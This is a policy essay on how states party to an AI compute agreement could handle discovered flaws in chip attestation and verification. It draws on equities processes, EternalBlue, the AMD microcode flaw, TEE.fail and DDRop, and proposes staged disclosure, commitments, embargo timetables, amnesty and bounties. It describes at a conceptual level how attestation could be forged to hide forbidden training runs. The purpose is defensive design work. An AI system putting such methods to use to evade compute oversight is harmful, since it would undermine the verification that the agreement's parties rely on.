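GCHQ (2018) published Britain's equities process in November 2018. A technical panel considers each flaw first. Its experts came from GCHQ, the NCSC, the wider intelligence community and the Ministry of Defence, according to the 2018 report by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the intelligence agencies. An Equity Board and an oversight committee sit above the panel. The board's chair usually comes from the NCSC, whose job is cyber defence (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*).

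Like the American board, the British one presumes that disclosure is in the national interest. In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, gave two grounds for an exception: an overriding intelligence case, or a risk that disclosure would make the product's users less secure. The second could matter for AI chips, because a flaw in their circuits may be impossible to repair. Officials review every decision within 12 months, or sooner if they receive new evidence.

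SecurityWeek calls the British and American processes almost identical and criticises both for leaving the decision to government agencies alone. GCHQ did invite an outside inspector, IPCO, to oversee the British process, and IPCO observed an Equity Board meeting in 2019. But GCHQ has no duty to publish reports, so the public cannot compare its record with the American one.

The two countries also exempt flaws that they receive from each other. This makes sense between allies, since neither would share a flaw if the other might disclose it. They can trust each other partly because they have shared intelligence for decades. A and B would have no such history, and each would want to know about the flaws that the other had received from its allies. OODA Loop reports that a Council on Foreign Relations task force has recommended expanding the US process internationally, but rivals would find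 it much harder than allies to weigh secrets together.

### EternalBlue and the Windows certificate flaw

A flaw in Microsoft's Windows illustrates what can follow when a state chooses secrecy. The NSA kept EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, for its own operations. Somebody stole it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. According to the Century Foundation, WannaCry caused havoc across Europe, particularly in British hospitals, and NotPetya, which appeared in Ukraine in June, was even more prolific. When the White House published its revised charter for deciding which flaws to disclose that November, The Washington Times (2017) and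 Dark Reading (2017) linked the release to public concern about the NSA's lost tools.

The other flaw, CVE-2020-0601, was in how Windows checked digital certificates. An attacker could use it to make a malicious program appear to come from a trusted company. The NSA told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in January 2020. The agency won praise for choosing defence over offence, though OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* was more sceptical about what the case showed.

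The certificate flaw is closer to what an AI agreement would face, because it made a computer accept a forged signature, which a false pass might also involve. The US government also relied on Windows to check certificates, which may have made disclosure an easier choice. If A relied on B's attestations, it would be in a similar position. But the NSA could expect a patch within weeks, whereas A might have to wait years for new chips.

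Secret exploits can be stolen, as EternalBlue was. Even if a state kept a false pass purely as insurance, a thief could take it and sell it to any party that wanted to cheat.

Neither case shows how often secrecy is the right choice. The public tends to hear about an undisclosed flaw when something goes wrong, while any terrorist plots or weapons programmes that such flaws helped to uncover mostly remain secret. Agencies can also choose which disclosures to publicise.

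### Does the reasoning carry over to a promise?

An equities board decides whether to disclose a flaw by considering what is best for its own country. With ordinary software, this gives it a reason to disclose, because the country's own hospitals and banks use the same products. In an AI agreement, much of the harm from secrecy would fall on the other parties. If state A's board found a flaw that let violations pass verification, it could count state B's misplaced confidence as a benefit. A would then be weighing its own advantage against the reliability it had promised B, which is hard to reconcile with good faith.

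Letting states keep flaws secret would also make truthful certificates less useful. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is hiding a run, and B's checks catch 70 per cent of hidden runs. After a clean result, B should lower its estimate to about 3 per cent. If B also thinks there is an even chance that A has kept secret a flaw that defeats the checks and would use it for any hidden run, the same result should lower the estimate only to about 7 per cent. This harms A too, even if it has kept no flaws secret, because it cannot prove that it hasn't.

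A's procedures could not reassure B either. The American process is mostly policy rather than law, so a president can change it. Healey told Zero Day that the default could easily shift from disclosing flaws to keeping them. If US senators find it hard to judge how their own government decides, a rival state would have little chance of judging it.

Two reasons for secrecy still apply. Evidence that A is cheating would help every honest party, and disclosure may endanger a spy's life whatever the treaty requires. But the first reason holds only if B eventually shares the evidence, and neither requires B to keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

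### Watching and exploiting

A state that finds a flaw can watch for signs that someone else is exploiting it, without exploiting it itself, but reporting the flaw immediately would warn the exploiter to stop. Suppose state B discovers how to copy a chip's private key and suspects that state A has already copied one. If A is careless when it forges certificates on another computer, B may receive two different certificates that have the same counter number and appear to come from the same chip. B can look for these in records that A has already sent, without touching A's machines.

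B exploits the flaw if it breaks into A's chips to look for a hidden run, even if its motive is to enforce the agreement. As a practical test, a finder is exploiting a flaw if it uses the flaw to gain access, information or a result that the agreement does not entitle it to. B may examine certificates that it received properly and test the flaw on its own equipment, but it may not read the memory of A's chips or trigger a false alarm in A's data centre.

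Exploiting a flaw also carries a risk that watching does not. When GCHQ reported a serious flaw to Microsoft, an article in Lawfare gave three possible explanations. GCHQ might have found the flaw and decided to report it, caught somebody else using it, or used it and had an opponent capture the method. The last possibility is especially worrying for an AI agreement, because if B used a false pass or a leak against A and A noticed, B would have taught A how to cheat or steal.

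Watching also has limits, because a careful forger with the right key may produce certificates that look entirely genuine. B could then watch for months and see no sign of forgery.

### A short delay without exploitation

An agreement could allow a finder to delay its report for intelligence reasons, provided it does not exploit the flaw in the meantime. The annual reviews in the American and British processes would be much too slow. Thirty days seems a more reasonable limit, although 10,000 chips could finish about 25 forbidden runs in that time. The delay should end immediately if the finder sees anyone exploiting the flaw, because it then has the evidence it was waiting for.

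A month would often be enough to protect a source. If B learned of the flaw from a spy, B's engineers could try to find it again in that time through ordinary testing, and B could then report it as their finding. This would not always work, and A might still wonder about the timing. But the danger to a source is mainly a reason to hide how B learned of the flaw, so it rarely justifies hiding the flaw itself for years.

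The parties would need to know when each delay began. As with planted flaws, each party could send the others a fingerprint of a sealed document, in this case every week. The document would contain either a description of a flaw or random text, and the party would have to open it 30 days later. A party could not quietly extend its delay, because the others would notice if a document stayed closed. If investigators later proved that a party had known about a flaw that it never described in a sealed document, that party could not claim to have been using a permitted delay.

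Some investigations would take longer than 30 days, so someone would have to decide whether to grant extensions. If A's equities board decided, it would be judging its own case. An independent inspector like IPCO would be better, but B would have little reason to trust an official A had appointed. B would find a foreign reviewer more credible, but A would have to trust that reviewer with the flaw and perhaps with facts that could identify its source.

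The compromise would not satisfy everyone who wants states to keep flaws secret, because it would stop B from using a leak to look for A's hidden runs, which may be the most valuable use of a secret flaw. But if B were allowed to do this, A could not tell an intrusion meant to catch cheating from one meant to steal its models, and it would expect the same freedom in B's data centres. Both states would then have good reason to keep their most valuable work away from the shared technology, and neither could check the work the other had moved.

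## The case for staged disclosure through a neutral technical body

Whoever finds a flaw and tells every party at once teaches them all how to cheat, but if each government decides for itself whether to disclose a flaw, its rivals cannot trust its silence. The parties could avoid part of both problems by setting up a technical body to receive flaw reports, test them and coordinate repairs. The finder would report to this body first. The body would then tell all the parties together and, once a repair was in place, the public.

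Staged disclosure could work because the parties need a warning much sooner than they need the method of attack. If state A finds a way to forge certificates, state B has to know quickly which chips to stop trusting and what it can check instead, but it does not need to know how to forge a certificate. The neutral body could release the warning within a day and hold back the method until engineers had prepared a repair.

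B would also have a reason to believe the warning without seeing the method, because the body could reproduce the attack on its own equipment and tell B that it works.

### Rules the body could adapt

Two international standards set out how to handle a reported flaw. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) gives guidelines on receiving reports and telling users about repairs, and ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers the investigation and repair in between. Both were written for manufacturers, and ISO limits 29147 to those that choose to practise disclosure. ISO/IEC is now revising 30111 to cover anyone who handles flaws, which would include a technical body, and a revision of 29147 registered in October 2025 would widen it similarly.

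The standards mostly assume one finder and one company. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, addresses flaws that affect many companies in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). A coordinator can pass the report to everyone affected and analyse the flaw when they disagree about it. The guidelines also describe a middle way between secrecy and full publication, in which the finder or manufacturer announces the affected product, the worst possible impact and the date of full disclosure, but gives no hint of how to exploit the flaw. In April 2016, for example, the developers of OpenSSL announced that they would repair several serious flaws five days later, so that users could prepare. The technical body's first notice to the parties could follow this pattern.

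A fixed deadline limits how long an embargo can last. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes flaws 45 days after it receives the report, whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to move the date if someone is exploiting the flaw, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the repair requires a change to an established standard.

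Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-finders, gives a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, or up to 14 more if a repair is nearly ready (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the manufacturer meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days after the repair so that users can install it. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since July 2025 the team has also been announcing each report, on a trial basis, within about a week of filing it, naming the product and the deadline. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, called the announcement an alert and not a blueprint for attackers.

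Before Google Project Zero used deadlines, it found that many repairs took more than six months and some never came. Of the 1,927 reports it counted between February 2015 and July 2025, manufacturers repaired 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, or 96.9 per cent in total. Deadlines do not always work, and on 3 November 2026 the team's *Reporting Transparency* listed six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

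When the deadline for repairing a flaw passes, the parties to an AI agreement would do better to stop trusting any chip that still has the flaw than to copy the existing penalty of publishing it. Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unrepaired flaw does little harm, because a typical report describes only one part of a working attack and anyone able to complete it could find other flaws. But a single flaw in a chip's boot code might be all a state needs to produce false passes.

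### Embargoes between rivals

The parties should settle the terms of an embargo in the agreement itself. CERT/CC advises participants to establish an embargo as early as possible and to ask newcomers to accept the existing terms, since a negotiation among many participants may fail. If A and B had to negotiate over each flaw, the finder could demand something in return for the details.

They would also have to decide when to tell the manufacturer, which normally hears first but may be under a rival government's influence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design of attestation stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid attestations for a fake device. The body could warn the parties first and then have the manufacturer's engineers work in its own laboratory.

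Embargoes on hardware flaws can last for months. Meltdown and Spectre were design flaws in widely used processors that let a program read memory it should not have had access to. Google Project Zero extended its deadline for them to 216 days, the longest of only ten extensions in 2,103 cases. The embargo ran from the start of June 2017 to 3 January 2018. Software updates could limit the damage but could not change the circuits in processors already in use.

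Suppose a similar flaw appeared in the chips that A and B use for verification. The manufacturer might tell its largest customers early so they could help test a repair. If those customers included A's cloud companies but none of B's, A's government might learn of the flaw months before B's. In 216 days, 10,000 H100-class chips could complete a single training run about 185 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Even if A's government never heard of the flaw, B would discover in January that A's companies had known since June. B would have good reason to doubt every certificate A sent in those seven months.

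Deciding fairly whom to tell early is hard. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* raises the question of how a coordinator should choose which service providers to notify. Google Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent choices about whom to include. It does not normally give Google's own product teams a head start either. A government that finds a flaw already has a head start, so it cannot fully copy this rule, but it can shorten that head start by reporting quickly.

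Companies sometimes hide flaws from one another on purpose, and FIRST lists a perceived competitive advantage among the reasons. Poor communication can also keep companies from learning about flaws they share. The web server flaw httpoxy was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times, but nobody investigated it widely across the affected products until attackers were using it in 2016. A flaw in verification chips could easily be missed in the same way if A used American chips and B used Chinese ones, since the two designs might contain the same mistake. A technical body could test both designs when it received a report about either.

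### The AMD microcode flaw

Microcode is the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. AMD's processors are supposed to load only microcode that AMD has signed. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found that the processors checked these signatures insecurely, and the flaw became public in February 2025. It let a server's owner load malicious microcode even when the server used SEV-SNP, AMD's feature for protecting customers' data from the owner. The flaw's catalogue number, CVE-2024-56161, includes the year 2024, which suggests that AMD or Google knew about it at least a month before publication.

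B could no longer be sure that A's processors carry out instructions as designed. This is more serious than a flaw in one program, because all software on the machine depends on the microcode, including the software that measures and reports what is running.

A microcode update can in principle repair such a flaw, so a technical body could set a short deadline. But A might install the update on the few machines that inspectors examine and keep its altered microcode on the rest. To detect this, B would need each processor to sign a statement of its microcode version with a key that the altered microcode could not use. If the processors could not do this, inspectors would have to install the update themselves.

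### TEE.fail and the owner of the machine

The TEE.fail attack defeated attestation itself. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they built their equipment for less than $1,000 and used it to extract signing keys from Intel processors that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. The keys let them sign attestation reports for computers that had no protection. They also ran work on AI chips outside the protected area while passing the attestation check for NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, which would be a false pass in A's data centre.

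The researchers told Intel about the attack in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel and AMD both published statements on 28 October, so Intel had about six months' notice and AMD less than three. All three companies are American, so the order probably mattered little to any government. But if A's data centres had used Intel's processors and B's had used AMD's, A might have learned of the problem through its supplier at least three months before B.

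No company fixed the underlying weakness. Intel told the researchers that an update could not fix the memory encryption in its current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because it does not promise that SEV-SNP will prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats a similar exclusion for physical attacks.

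The exclusion makes some commercial sense. Chuang and colleagues explain that manufacturers design these features for data centres and rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the machines. Under an AI agreement, A would be the operator and B would use the chips to check on A, so the manufacturer's promise would not cover the party most likely to attack the machines.

The attack has since become easier. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes during a single visit. Afterwards the attacker needs only software, and on Intel's machines can make an altered system pass as an approved one. The paper includes access under government compulsion among the ways an attacker might reach a machine, though a state that owned the data centre would not need to compel anyone.

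An AI agreement therefore needs its own definition of a flaw. If A's engineers reported TEE.fail only to Intel or AMD, the company would tell them it was out of scope, and under ordinary disclosure practice the matter could end there. A technical body should accept reports of any way to produce a false pass, a false alarm or a leak, even if it requires opening the machine. The body would also need remedies that do not depend on the manufacturer, such as seals, cameras and inspectors.

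As customers, the parties could also bargain with manufacturers. Governments about to approve millions of chips for use under an agreement might persuade a company to promise that its chips will resist attacks by their owners. This would help only with future chips.

### Proving the date of a finding

An embargo can lead to arguments about who knew what and when. Suppose A reports a flaw on 3 March, and in April B says it found the same flaw in February. B may be telling the truth, in which case it kept the flaw from A for weeks, or it may have learned of the flaw from a leak and be protecting its source.

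A cryptographic commitment, like the fingerprints of planted flaws and sealed documents, can settle part of the argument. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint:

1. The finder writes a report, *m*, and chooses a long random number, *r*.
2. It computes the fingerprint *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function, and sends *c* to every party. Each party records the date.
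3. When the embargo ends, the finder releases *r* and *m*. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and check that it matches *c*.

The random number prevents the other parties from guessing the contents. Without it, if reports followed a standard form with a million possible combinations of component, software version and type of flaw, B could quickly compute a fingerprint for each combination and see which one matched. With a 256-bit random number, B would also have to guess which of about 10⁷⁷ numbers A had chosen.

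To replace the report later, A would need two reports with the same fingerprint. With a sound 256-bit hash function, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts per second would take roughly ten trillion years.

Some security researchers already do this informally. In a forum discussion titled *Project Zero*, the commenter tptacek describes the classic practice of announcing a serious flaw in a named product together with a fingerprint of the evidence. In the dispute over the February finding, B would have to reveal evidence matching a fingerprint it had sent in February. If it had sent none, nobody would have to accept its claim.

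A commitment proves only that the finder knew of a flaw by the date it sent the report's fingerprint. The finder could have exploited the flaw for two years before then. A party could also send fingerprints of hundreds of speculative reports and later open only the one that turned out to be right. The agreement could prevent this by requiring the finder to give the technical body the full report on the same day as the fingerprint. The body would then open every report, including the wrong ones.

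### A timetable for the data centre

Suppose A's engineers find a flaw in the boot code of their 10,000 H100-class chips that allows false passes, and new software can repair it. B's data centres use the same chips. The parties could follow a timetable like this one:

| Time after A confirms the flaw | What happens | Who knows the method |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A sends a fingerprint of its report to every party and the sealed report to the technical body | A |
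| Hour 12 | The body has read the report and made a first check. Inspectors have reached the data centres, and operators pause the affected chips | A and four reviewers |
| Hour 24 | The body has reproduced the attack. It sends every party the same notice, which names the devices, the kind of harm and the temporary checks | A and four reviewers |
| Day 3 | The chips restart under inspection, and the manufacturer's engineers begin the repair in the body's laboratory | A, the reviewers and eight repair engineers |
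| Day 30 | Every party receives the repair, A's full report and the random number that opens the fingerprint | All parties |
| Day 45 | The parties stop accepting certificates from chips that still run the old software | All parties |
| Day 75 | The body publishes the report | Everyone |

The pause comes before the notice because a forbidden run on this many chips takes little more than a day. Someone who started one at hour 0 would be about 43 per cent finished by hour 12.

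Pausing chips is expensive. If a chip costs $30,000, the price Baker and colleagues used, and lasts four years, 10,000 idle chips lose about $205,000 of their value each day. Four million lose about $82 million a day, not counting the work their owners could have done with them. The body would therefore need to make a quick first check of each report before pausing any chips, perhaps by asking the finder for a demonstration, though some false reports would still get through.

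On day 30 the parties get both the repair and the method, because the repair alone would reveal much of the method. Google Project Zero considers releasing a source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, since attackers study patches to find out what they fix. If the body released only the patch, only the parties with skilled engineers would work out the method. The parties would also want to examine the new software before trusting it.

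B will want to know whether A forged any certificates before it reported the flaw. B cannot search its old records for forgeries without knowing what to look for, and telling B could reveal how to forge certificates. Instead, both states could deposit copies of their certificates with the technical body, which would search them all in the first few days and send the results to every party.

The timetable should be much shorter if anyone is already exploiting the flaw. Google's seven-day limit would be too long, since A's 10,000 chips could finish almost six forbidden runs in that time. The body could keep the affected chips switched off and give every party the method immediately, since secrecy would then mainly protect the party that was cheating.

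### If the body leaks

A body that collects methods of cheating would be an obvious target for spies. CERT/CC calculates that if each participant in a case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 per cent with 10 participants, 10 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000. Cases involving ordinary software can be this large. When researchers found a flaw in the widely used program Log4j, CERT/CC notified 1,643 companies.

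The sample timetable has only four reviewers and eight repair engineers. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the group's risk of a leak is about 1.2 per cent. But each person's chance could be higher, because intelligence services would certainly try to recruit them, which they rarely do with people who repair ordinary software for private companies. If the chance were 5 per cent each, the group's risk would be 46 per cent.

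The parties could reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the embargo short, which CERT/CC considers more reliable than limiting the number of participants. Having inspectors in the data centres from hour 12 would also limit the harm, because a party that obtained the method would still have to hide a run from them. If the body noticed a leak, it could give everyone the method at once, leaving the parties in much the same position as if the finder had told them all at the start. An undetected leak would be worse because one party could have the method for up to a month before the others.

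Punishing a leak would be difficult. FIRST suggests that a group sharing confidential reports could expel a member that leaks them. The parties could hardly expel B from an agreement whose main purpose is to limit what B does. They could bar B's nationals from reviewing reports for a few years, though B might not care much if it had already got what it wanted.

### Staff who answer to governments

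Even if nobody leaks, the body's staff will be citizens of some country and somebody will pay them. CERT/CC has had this problem from the start. The US Defense Department was funding the centre when it adopted its 45-day rule in 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). A rival government would be unlikely to tell the centre how to defeat that government's own verification, even though the funding does not mean that the department read reports early or delayed them.

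The parties could make the staff's loyalties matter less. A finder could encrypt its report so that reading it would require the keys of any three of five officers, all from different states. The notices could go out automatically at hour 24 and day 30 unless a majority of the officers voted to send them sooner. An official who wanted to bury a report would then have to stop the automatic notices in view of colleagues from rival states.

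Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China receive every report unfiltered. For flaw reports, this rule would give both countries the method within hours, while the other parties waited 30 days, so the draft would need an exception.

The two main rival governments might refuse to let an international official know how to defeat their chips when they did not know themselves. In that case, a reviewer from each country could open the report in the same room at the same time, and everyone could assume that both governments would know the method by that evening. The method would no longer be secret from either government, but both would learn it at about the same time. Equal notice is probably more valuable than secrecy, because each government can prepare for a method of cheating that it knows its rival has. The embargo would still keep the method from other states and from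 criminals.

### When nobody can repair the chip

Staged disclosure assumes that a repair will eventually arrive. For a flaw like TEE.fail, the parties might wait years for new chips. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Details of the flaw would probably leak during an embargo that long.

Google Project Zero applies the same deadlines to hardware as to software and believes these deadlines have led manufacturers to invest more in security. On 9 October 2026, it gave AMD the usual 90 days to repair a flaw in its Radeon graphics products. But a deadline has no such effect on a company that has already refused to make a repair, and in that case Project Zero publishes the details immediately. A technical body could do something similar and end the embargo as soon as other checks were ready to replace the faulty chips.

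Those checks could start with a register of trusted machines. After TEE.fail, some users began to accept attestations only from processors they knew to be in secure places. Sakurai's system does this with certificates. An organisation reads the unique identity number of each processor it manages, signs it and publishes the result. Anyone who receives an attestation can then check that it came from a processor on the organisation's list. Registering a processor takes about 7 milliseconds, so registering 10,000 would take little more than a minute of computing. The organisation can also remove a compromised machine from the list without waiting for the manufacturer.

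If A bought a spare server and secretly extracted its key, the register would stop A from using that key to sign reports for its data centre, because the server would not be listed. Sakurai assumes that the organisation managing the machines is trustworthy and keeps attackers away from them. A is the party under inspection, so the technical body would have to keep the register instead. Its inspectors would check each machine on arrival, reset any keys that A might already have copied, where the hardware allows this, and seal the machine before listing it. Sakurai's prototype covers processors based on Intel, AMD and Arm technology, so the parties would also need an equivalent for the AI chips.

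The seals would then have to remain secure, because A needs only one brief visit to a machine to install a device like DDRop. If each server holds eight AI chips, A's data centre has 1,250 servers. Ten inspectors spending five minutes on each server could check them all in about ten and a half hours, which is feasible after an alarm but too slow to do every day. Between inspections, B would depend on cameras and seals, which may also have flaws.

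## The case for rewards and amnesty

A technical body can do nothing about a flaw until somebody reports it, and the finder may lose by reporting. A state that reports a false pass may have to pause its data centre, buy new chips and explain how long it has known, whereas it risks little by keeping quiet. Supporters of rewards argue that a duty to report will fail as long as finders lose more by reporting than by staying silent. They would pay finders who come forward and grant them amnesty for at least some of what they did before reporting.

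### Why a duty can discourage testing

Serious flaws are often expensive to find. A's engineers might need a year in a well-equipped laboratory to find one in a chip's circuits, and A will pay for this only if it expects to gain from the result.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, analysed a similar decision by buyers and sellers. A prospective buyer of land can pay for a survey to learn whether the land contains minerals. If the law made the buyer share the result, the seller would raise the price if the survey found any, so the buyer would have little reason to pay for it. Shavell concluded that buyers may acquire socially useful information only if they are free to keep it private, but that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers.

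The difference may arise because sellers often learn about defects just by owning what they sell, as a homeowner discovers termites, whereas buyers have to invest in finding out. Dari-Mattiacci, Onderstal and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Silence*, trace this explanation to the legal scholar Anthony Kronman. In their own model, buyers do search more when the default rule lets them keep quiet, though in some situations a duty to disclose is still better overall.

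A would find some flaws by accident and others by searching for them. A duty to report would not prevent accidental discoveries, such as a technician noticing during routine maintenance that a chip's counter has reset. But it could deter A from paying a team to attack the chips. Suppose the team costs $20 million and has a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw, which would be worth $100 million to A as a secret. A expects to gain $10 million (0.3 × 100 − 20), so it hires the team. If A had to report the flaw, it would gain only the repair of its own equipment, worth perhaps $40 million, and lose $30 million to the pause and new parts, for a net gain of $10 million. The search would then bring in $3 million on average (0.3 × 10), less than the $20 million it costs, so A would not test the chips, and a less scrupulous state might find the flaw first.

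Abolishing the duty to report would lead A to test again, but it would not help B, because A would keep the result to itself. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) found that society can be better off when companies may hide what they learn about their products' dangers. In its model, companies that can hide bad results test more, and society benefits because they also publish more good results. The parties to an AI agreement mainly need the bad results, and A would struggle to prove a good one, since failing to find a flaw does not show that a chip is sound. The argument therefore supports paying for tests more than a right to silence. If the parties covered the team's $20 million cost, A would expect to gain $3 million from the search even under a duty to report.

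The parties could also make testing compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would do no harm if regulators could perfectly control how much companies tested, but regulators know too little to do this. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A could likewise run every test on an agreed list and skip unlisted tests that it expected to reveal a flaw, and it would often know which those were. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that compulsory disclosure stops being the ideal rule when owners know more about their property than others do even before investigating it.

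### South Africa and the Omicron variant

Other parties' reactions can also harm those who report a problem. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that could become international health emergencies. On 25 November 2021 South Africa announced that its scientists had detected a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, which the WHO named Omicron. Other countries quickly banned travel from southern Africa, some less than a day after South Africa confirmed the variant, according to BusinessLIVE's *SA wants countries to reconsider travel bans over Omicron variant* (2021). The South African government compared the bans to a punishment for its skill in genetic sequencing.

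In a quick survey, more than 600 South African tourism businesses estimated that they had lost over $63 million from cancelled bookings within days of the bans, according to Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules*. Omicron may not even have originated in South Africa (Medical Xpress, 2021). The Netherlands found at least two cases in samples it had collected before South Africa's announcement but faced no bans, according to Daily Maverick.

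Before the Omicron travel bans, WHO members had pledged not to interfere significantly with international traffic during an emergency without a proper scientific justification, according to South China Morning Post's *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre*. WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said that the system discouraged countries from warning others. South Africa feared the same effect, according to *South Africa dismayed at 'punishment' for honesty over Omicron variant*.

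Nobody knows whether any government later kept quiet because of the travel bans. A new variant is also hard to hide for long, because it spreads to countries with their own laboratories. A state that expected punishment for disclosing a chip flaw would have more to gain from silence than South Africa did, because the flaw does not spread.

An AI agreement could avoid the mistake by basing the response on the equipment, not on who reported the flaw. If A reports a flaw in a chip that B also uses, operators in both countries should pause their use of that chip. The technical body could also conceal who made the report. South Africa could not have announced Omicron anonymously, but a flaw in a widely used chip gives little clue to who found it. In the timetable for staged disclosure, A reveals its identity by sending a fingerprint of its report to every party. A could instead send the fingerprint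 to the body, which would publish it without naming A. But if only two or three states could have found the flaw, the others would probably guess who reported it.

### Leniency for cartels

Protection from unfair treatment may be enough to persuade a state to disclose a flaw it has only found, but a state that has used a flaw needs forgiveness. Competition authorities have long offered forgiveness to members of cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Because the members hold most of the evidence, many authorities promise leniency to the first one that confesses.

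The U.S. Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, sets out the American rules. A company that confesses before an investigation begins escapes criminal charges if nobody else has already told the department about the cartel. The company must report the offence promptly after discovering it, cooperate fully, and do its best to compensate the victims. It must not have forced others to join the cartel or clearly led it. Once an investigation has begun, the first company to qualify can still escape charges if the department does not yet have enough evidence to convict it. A company that needs time to gather evidence can request a "marker", which holds its place in line. No other member can obtain a marker in the meantime.

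Offering amnesty only to the first member of a group to confess gives each member a reason to confess before the others. The same offer would put less pressure on a state that exploits a flaw alone, because it has no partners who might confess first. But the state would still have to worry that another state might find the flaw, that an official might talk, or that the company that sold it the flaw might also sell information about the purchase. An amnesty that ended as soon as anyone else disclosed the flaw would therefore restore some of the pressure to confess first.

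Measuring whether leniency works is difficult because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) instead worked out how leniency should change the number of cartels that authorities discover. If it exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump when the programme starts. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller examined 207 cartels discovered in the United States between 1985 and 2005, a period that included the strengthening of the country's leniency programme in 1993. The study used a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts of events, to allow for other influences such as economic output, fines and the department's budget. Discoveries peaked after the change and then fell, which is consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence.

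The fall could also mean that the remaining cartels had learned to hide better, and Miller studied only one country. Borrell, García and colleagues (2022) describe the wider evidence as mixed in *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs*. They compared the European Union, which introduced leniency in 1996, with Spain, which waited until 2008. After leniency began, the cartels that authorities discovered had lasted about twice as long as before, but in the long run they lasted about half as long. In theory, leniency that works should produce this pattern, because the weakest cartels collapse at once, so authorities at first discover the durable ones, and later cartels find it harder to survive. But Borrell and colleagues could not tell whether leniency also strengthened the most stable cartels, which may still be secret.

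Companies' applications for leniency in OECD countries fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). One possible reason is that leniency does not protect a company from lawsuits by the cartel's victims. According to JD Supra, a European Commission official named Jaspers said that lawsuits for damages almost always follow a Commission decision against a cartel. Jaspers still opposed protecting the first applicant from these lawsuits, because this could discourage other companies from applying, and the Commission often needs evidence from several. A state that confessed to breaching an AI agreement would similarly worry that the other parties might forgive the breach but retaliate with tariffs or tighter export controls on chips. An amnesty would have to rule these out as well.

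### Immunity for pilots

A state might also send false certificates by accident, for example because of a mistake in its own software. American aviation has a system for unintentional violations. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, mechanics and others can report safety problems, including their own violations. If they report in time, the regulator may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licences.

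Reporters must file within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The immunity excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a lack of competence. It also excludes anyone the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years.

Reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names and returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter, who can keep it as proof of when they filed. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports and says that NASA has never breached their confidentiality. The analysts are mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from also working for the FAA or an airline.

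The system attracts many reports without paying for any. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, about 85 per cent of them forwarded by airlines, and predicted a significant loss of safety data if the protections ended. The prediction is plausible, but the number of reports cannot confirm it, because nobody knows how many people would have reported without immunity. People also choose what to report, so the total does not show how many violations occur or what share of them the system captures.

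An AI agreement could adopt the ten-day rule for honest mistakes. If A discovered that a software error had left some of its training runs out of its certificates, it could correct the records without a penalty. But the aviation rules would not protect a state that had used a flaw on purpose. To cover that case, the parties would need something closer to cartel leniency.

### Bounties for companies and researchers

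Technology companies often pay outsiders who report flaws in their products, a practice called a bug bounty. The technical body could run one for all shared verification technology, and it could pay for reports of physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which manufacturers exclude from their security guarantees. Payment would most help attract reports from people who would rather not sell flaws to a government but cannot afford to work for nothing.

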